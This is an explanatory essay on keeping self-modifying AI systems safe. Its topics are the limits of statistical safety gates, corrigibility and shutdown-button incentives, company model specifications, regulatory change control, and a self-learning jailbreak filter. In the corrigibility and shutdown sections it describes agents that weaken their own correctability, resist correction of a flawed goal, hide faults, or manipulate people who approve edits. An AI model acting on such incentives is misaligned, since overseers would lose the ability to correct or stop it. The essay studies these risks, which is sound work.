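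TPR(δ) = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(δ) + *s*)

For *N* proposals and a total risk budget *B*, it does best to spread the budget evenly. The ceiling on useful acceptances is then

*U* = *N* × TPR(*B*/*N*)

With *s* = 2, *B* = 1 and 100 proposals, each test may accept an unsafe proposal with probability at most 0.01. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.33, and adding 2 gives −0.33. The true positive rate is at most Φ(−0.33), or about 0.37, so the ceiling is about 37 acceptances. With 10,000 proposals, the error rate per test must fall to 0.0001. The same calculation then gives a true positive rate of at most 0.043 and a ceiling of about 430 acceptances. Increasing the number of proposals a hundredfold raises the ceiling less than twelvefold.

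The table shows the ceiling for *B* = 1 and several separations.

| Proposals | *s* = 0.09 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 33 | 430 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 87 | 2,950 |

Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated physical systems. At that level, the gate is barely better than chance. A separation of 2 would be much better.

The ceiling is calculated as if every proposal were safe, and the error budget as if every proposal were unsafe. If half of 100 proposals are safe, the gate with *s* = 2 accepts about 19 safe changes and, on average, 0.5 unsafe ones. A budget of 1 also allows a high risk of error, since if all 100 proposals were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%. With a budget of 0.05, the ceilings for *s* = 2 fall to about 10 acceptances from 100 proposals and 78 from 10,000.

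### When the impossibility result holds

The ceiling limits how fast acceptances can accumulate. Scrivens also proves a stronger result, that under certain conditions their expected total stays finite forever. The conditions are:

- The error rates fall at least as fast as *c*/*n*<sup>*p*</sup> for some *p* greater than 1.
- The safe and unsafe distributions overlap, so that any range of scores that safe proposals can reach also has a positive probability for unsafe ones.
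- The Rényi divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how strongly some scores can favour safety, is finite for some order above *p*/(*p* − 1).
- The distributions stay the same from one step to the next.

Under these conditions, TPR<sub>*n*</sub> is at most a constant times δ<sub>*n*</sub><sup>β</sup>, where β is less than 1 but *p*β is greater than 1. The true positive rates then fall faster than 1/*n*, so their sum is finite. The bell curves in the example satisfy the conditions on overlap and divergence for every *p* above 1. The schedule 6δ/(π²*n*²) has *p* = 2, so a gate using it with such scores would eventually stop accepting changes.

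The first condition excludes some slower schedules whose sum is still finite. One is δ<sub>*n*</sub> = 1/(*n* ln² *n*), starting at *n* = 2, which adds up to about 2.1. Scrivens concedes that the proof doesn't cover it and that the best classifier may satisfy both requirements. With bell curves, it does. For large *n*, the true positive rate is at least

*e*<sup>*s*√(2 ln *n*) − *s*²/2</sup> / (*n* ln² *n*)

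The exponential eventually grows faster than ln² *n*, so the terms become larger than 1/*n* and their sum is infinite. The gate can then keep accepting useful changes indefinitely while the total risk stays finite. An appendix to the paper claims that this is impossible for every schedule with a finite sum, but its proof gives only a bound that grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't rule this case out.

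The escape depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where an extremely high score is overwhelming evidence of safety. Suppose instead that no score is more than 50 times as likely for a safe proposal as for an unsafe one. Then TPR<sub>*n*</sub> can't exceed 50δ<sub>*n*</sub>, and an error budget of 1 allows at most 50 useful acceptances, whatever the schedule. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own gates when the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed bound. In their example with 512 observations, however, the limit on acceptances is 2<sup>512</sup> times the error budget, which is far too large to matter in practice.

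The finite ceiling applies even with the slower schedule. The test never stops accepting changes, but it accepts them less and less often. A designer can raise the ceiling by finding scores that better separate safe changes from unsafe ones, or by limiting proposals to kinds of changes that are easier to judge.

### Staying within a verified region

Scrivens recommends verification instead of classification. The verifier starts with a controller known to be safe in a given set of situations. If the controller's path always stays at least *m* from every obstacle, and a change of size 1 in its weights moves the path by at most *K*, then any change smaller than *m*/*K* is safe. With a margin of 0.3 metres and a *K* of 10 metres, the verifier can accept every change smaller than 0.03. It never accepts a controller that is unsafe in those situations, and it can keep accepting safe ones.

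The paper presents this as a fundamental difference between classifiers and verifiers. But the verifier also computes a number, the distance from the original weights, and compares it with a threshold. The impossibility result does not apply to it because no unsafe controller lies within the permitted distance, so the overlap condition is not met for this number. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing how much a change in the weights can affect the path.

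Counting acceptances also overstates how much the verifier lets the system change. Even after an infinite number of accepted changes, the system would still be close to the original controller. To go further, the designer has to verify a new starting point. Scrivens calculated the size of the safe region for a simplified model on the scale of a language model with 7 billion weights, and only about two steps of fine-tuning fitted inside it.

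A test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, used a larger region based on an estimate of *K*, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, did not double. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. A model can predict text well and still help with fraud, and nobody has a comparable formula for how far a change in the weights can alter a model's refusals.

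### Changes that make later correction harder

A system can pass every test of its present behaviour and still become harder to correct. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this the utility–learning tension. An agent that edits itself to raise its score may damage its ability to learn from later feedback.

Suppose an agent learns from task rewards and human corrections, and can edit how much weight it gives to each. Corrections sometimes lower its score, so halving their weight improves the score slightly and passes the fixed test. After ten such changes, a correction has less than a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may still do its work well and refuse every harmful request in the test set. But if its owner discovers a new kind of mistake, the usual amount of feedback will hardly change its behaviour. This can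 happen even if the agent has no goal of resisting correction.

Wang and colleagues describe other ways to reach the same result. An agent may simplify its internal representations and lose a distinction needed to understand a correction, such as the difference between persuading and deceiving. It may change its own rule for accepting edits so that it rejects corrections. Or it may become so flexible that it memorises each correction as an isolated exception. An earlier paper by Wang and others provides the theory behind this argument. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises its main result as an exact condition on capacity, which is roughly the variety of functions a learner can represent. If self-edits can increase capacity without limit, no fixed amount of feedback is guaranteed to be enough.

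There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. Neural networks can lose their ability to learn during long training, which supports part of the argument. Wang and colleagues add a small artificial experiment, but they don't claim to have observed the problem in deployed agents.

Their proposals include a second gate that tests how well a candidate can still learn. The gate would give a copy of the candidate a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including on related cases outside the batch. It would reject the candidate if the change fell below a minimum. Designers could also reserve some of the model's capacity for future corrections and keep ordinary training from using it.

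Each such test requires a trial round of training, so it takes more compute than asking the candidate a set of questions. It also covers only the kinds of corrections in the batch. A system that learns readily from its owner's corrections may learn just as readily from an attacker's, so the designer must also control who can send corrections.

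## Who may revise the safety core

Someone has to be able to change a safety core that turns out to be wrong, but the rest of the system must not be able to change it. A core is therefore closed only to particular parties, such as the agent, its users or the company that deploys it. Even Meyer left it to management to close a design document, and management could presumably reopen it too.

### Repairing a fault

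Suppose a company's payment checker rejects any amount above 500, but its author forgot about currencies. A payment of 500 Kuwaiti dinars, worth well over 1,000 euros, passes. The company could leave the checker alone and add a second check that converts the currency first.

In the second edition of his textbook (1997), Meyer explained that the open/closed principle is for adapting sound modules. He advised programmers to fix a faulty module directly rather than leave it unchanged and correct the problem in a class that inherits from it. His one possible exception was faulty software that the programmer isn't free to modify. Skeet quotes a similar summary of Meyer's rule, under which programmers could change a finished class only to correct errors.

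An added check can block what an overly permissive core lets through, but it can't repair a core that blocks too much. Suppose the core blocks payments to a hospital because the hospital's name resembles one on a sanctions list. A second check can't release them, because each payment needs the approval of both. Someone has to edit the core or let the payments go around it, which would end its closed authority.

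A repair to the safety core deliberately changes some verdicts, so programs that relied on the old ones may fail. When a change matters to clients, the blog post *Choosing the correct openings and closures* advises developers to "stop pretending it's the same module". For a safety core, that means assigning a new version number and retesting whatever depended on the old version.

### The editing route as a target

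If nobody can edit the safety core, its mistakes last as long as the system does. But allowing someone to edit it means that an attacker may steal that person's password, or an agent may persuade them to approve a bad change.

Requiring several people to approve changes reduces the risk of capture, but it can also delay repairs. Suppose each of three approvers has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency, all independently.

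| Approval needed from | Attacker can change the core | Urgent repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring two out of three approvers to agree is better on both counts than relying on a single person. The advantage shrinks if the approvers tend to fail together, as Ouroboros's reviewing models might, for example, if they all read the same misleading report.

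### When an agent protects its goals

Even a well-guarded editing route is of little use if the agent works against the people who use it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They require at least four things of such a system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
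- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

They argue that most goals give an agent an incentive to prevent its programmers from changing its goal. An agent that wants to maximise some quantity will usually get less of it if its programmers give it a different goal.

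In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

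| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it account for how the change will affect its later actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | It keeps its goal |

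Suppose the agent now wins 60% of its games, but would win only 5% after the change because it would no longer have a reason to play well. A hedonistic agent compares a future score of 1 with 0.6 and submits the command. A realistic agent compares 0.05 with 0.6 and doesn't submit it. An ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% either way.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that are also optimal for its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite its code to run faster. Its goal stays closed to change without any frozen component, and the designer doesn't need to penalise self-modification.

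A problem arises when the original goal is wrong. If the designer rewarded capturing pieces instead of winning, a corrected agent would capture fewer pieces, so the uncorrected agent would count the correction as a loss. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent will resist such changes. They argue this informally and do not prove it, because their model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. If an agent is meant to improve its goal through learning, they also expect it to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

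Current language models don't calculate expected utility in this way, so the theorems don't predict what any particular product will do. But they do show that if safety rules are part of an agent's goal, the agent may protect the mistakes in those rules as firmly as the rest.

### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would remove the incentive to resist shutdown. In their three-step model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent is scored on its ordinary task. If they do, the agent receives a fixed score *c* for shutting down and less for anything else.

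The choice of *c* is delicate. Suppose the agent has three possible first actions:

| First action | Score if nobody presses the button | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Hide a fault from the programmers | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

With *c* = 5, the expected scores are 7.5, 8.6 and 5.4, so the agent hides the fault. With *c* = 12, they are 11, 9.3 and 11.7, so it does something alarming to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. Even if an action lowers the agent's task score, the agent will prefer it to normal work when the action makes a press less likely and *c* is low enough, or when it makes a press more likely and *c* is high enough.

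They suggest setting *c* to the best score available without a press, which is 10 here. The expected scores are then 10, 9.1 and 9.9, and the agent works normally. But if hiding the fault did not lower the score, the agent would get 10 either way and have no reason to avoid hiding it. It would also have no reason to repair a broken button. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

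They also reject penalising deception as a remedy, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. More generally, they consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

Simplex can restrain even a hostile controller, but only because its core can check the physical effects of the controller's commands. No core can check every way an agent might influence the people allowed to edit that core, so the agent's willingness to accept correction matters much more when the risk is such influence.

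### Two companies' written rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases, such as requests for help with weapons that could kill many people. Neither the businesses that deploy Claude nor their users can switch these rules off, and Claude is supposed to follow them even when someone argues persuasively for an exception.

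Anthropic can change the constitution and expects to. When aims conflict, it wants Claude to generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This is close to what Soares and colleagues call corrigibility. The constitution also distinguishes Anthropic's official decisions from those of someone who has stolen the weights or an employee who trains the model without authorisation. Claude should stop helping such people, but it still shouldn't deceive them or resist being shut down.

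OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. It described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which developers and users can't override, from defaults, which they can. For instance, a developer can restrict a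 model to questions about cooking, and a user can ask for shorter answers.

The same document therefore combines open and closed design. The defaults are extension points, as in a software framework, while the hard rules are closed to everyone except OpenAI, so outsiders depend on how OpenAI makes its revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar both philosophically and in practice. This revision was therefore modest, but nothing in the chain of command would prevent a larger one.

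### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem from outside the company. Requiring a new approval for every update to an AI product would lead manufacturers to put off repairs, but if updates never needed approval, the original approval would soon mean little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

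Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans, and its plan covers retraining on images from new scanners. The protocol might require the program to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. The manufacturer can then retrain the program repeatedly within these limits, but needs new approval before the program can also detect tumours. Changing the plan, for example to lower the minimum to 88%, generally needs approval too. The weights are open to the manufacturer, while the permitted changes and the tests are closed. A monitor has the same structure on a smaller scale if its operator fixes the recalibration procedure but lets the threshold change.

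The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial. A customer who substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties.

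The EU procedure often involves less outside control than the American one. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, whereas the FDA must authorise a change control plan. A provider that describes future changes very broadly could therefore have a lot of freedom until an authority objects.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Many systems already on the market by then will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. That gives providers a reason not to change old systems, even to fix faults.

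| Procedure | What is closed | Closed to whom | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Firm rules for some high-stakes cases | Deploying businesses, users and Claude | Anthropic, through its official processes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Hard rules above developers' and users' instructions | Developers, users and the model | OpenAI |
| FDA change control plan | The range of permitted changes and the protocol for testing them | The manufacturer | The FDA, usually on a new application |
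| EU AI Act | The system as assessed, apart from changes documented in advance | The provider and its customers | The provider, through a new assessment, with an outside body in some cases |

### Rules and the mechanisms behind them

A written rule and the mechanism that enforces it can fail separately. When OpenAI states that users can't override a hard rule, it describes how it wants the model to behave, but the model does so only as far as training has succeeded, and a jailbreak may still work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, reports that current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz doubts that the Spec's new examples will help much with difficult cases, because in many of those examples several principles already point to the same answer.

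An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk and called the document "just one component" of the company's safety strategy. Other components act directly on a running system. For example, OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on monitors that read a model's internal activity to help detect and interrupt behaviour that breaks its policies. Such a monitor can stop an answer even if training has failed to instil the rule, but someone has to update it when OpenAI revises the Spec, or it will keep enforcing the old rule.

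The regulatory plans depend on legal enforcement, which can penalise a manufacturer for releasing an unauthorised update but doesn't stop a hospital's computer from installing it. The manufacturer could add a technical barrier by making the device accept only updates with a valid digital signature, and signing only those that pass the tests in the plan. The signature would prove who had approved the update but not that the tests were adequate, and anyone who obtained the signing key could approve a harmful change.

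### Safety rules that learn at runtime

Some researchers object to closed safety rules altogether. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks after a model's release, and a fixed filter stays vulnerable until people notice the problem, write a patch and distribute it. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, proposes a system that writes its own defences as it runs, the Self-Improving Safety Framework. It handles each request in these steps:

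1. A filter called the Warden compares the request with its stored rules and blocks it if one matches.
2. Otherwise, the protected model writes an answer.
3. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o with strict instructions, reads the request and the answer before the user sees them. It withholds the answer if it finds it harmful.
4. After each such block, another model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a new rule for the Warden. The rule is either a text pattern or a limit on how closely a request's embedding may resemble that of the blocked one.

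Slater tested the framework on Mistral-7B, a model without safety training, using 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The Warden started each of five trials with no rules. On average, 0.27% of the requests produced a harmful answer that reached the user. The framework wrote about 240 rules per trial, and the Warden blocked 278 of the 520 requests before they reached the model.

The rules also worked on new requests. In another test, the framework learned from 260 requests, and Slater then froze its rules. The Warden blocked 178 of the other 260, the judge caught 81, and one got through.

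For comparison, the fixed safety classifier Llama Guard 4 missed 7.88% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 43.08% of 520 harmless ones. The learned rules wrongly blocked 4.38% of 260 harmless requests. The whole framework probably blocks more harmless requests than that, because the figure excludes the judge's false alarms, which occurred on 8 of 200 harmless examples in a separate test.

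These results are weak evidence that safety rules have to learn. Slater concedes that the attack success rate would stay low with the Warden switched off, because the low rate is mostly due to the judge, which doesn't learn and recognised harmful content from the first request. Learning speeds up the blocking of attacks, since the Warden needs 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge about a second, but every harmless request that passes the Warden still has to wait for the judge.

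The framework is a fairly conventional open/closed design, with a fixed judge and a growing set of rules in front of it. A new rule can block more requests, but it can't release an answer that the judge has withheld. If the learning goes wrong, the main danger is that the system refuses too much. For example, one generated rule blocks any request in which "crack", "bypass", "hack" or "decrypt" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security", so it would also stop someone asking how to protect a company from criminals who crack passwords.

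An attacker could exploit this by sending requests designed to produce overly broad rules, until the system became useless to legitimate users. Slater identifies this attack but didn't test the framework against it. A human operator can review the rules and switch off bad ones, which brings back some of the manual work the framework was supposed to remove. The framework also has no way to retire obsolete rules, so they accumulate.

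The judge runs on OpenAI's servers, and Slater notes that its behaviour may change without notice. The core is therefore closed to the operator, to users and to the learning process, but OpenAI can change it and may not know that anyone is using the model as a safety core. Slater also treated the judge's measurements as reliable in the experiments, so the 0.27% figure may leave out harmful answers that the judge failed to recognise. The judge caught all 200 harmful examples in its validation test, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. All the attacks were single, direct requests, whereas the case for learning at runtime rests on attacks that nobody has foreseen.

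A system can also adapt its safety rules quickly while people decide what to change. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) have language models debate whether a text breaks the rules in an external policy document. When the researchers replaced the safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, the system classified cases with 90% accuracy without retraining. An organisation could correct a faulty rule in minutes this way, but an intruder with write access to the policy document could change the rule just as quickly.
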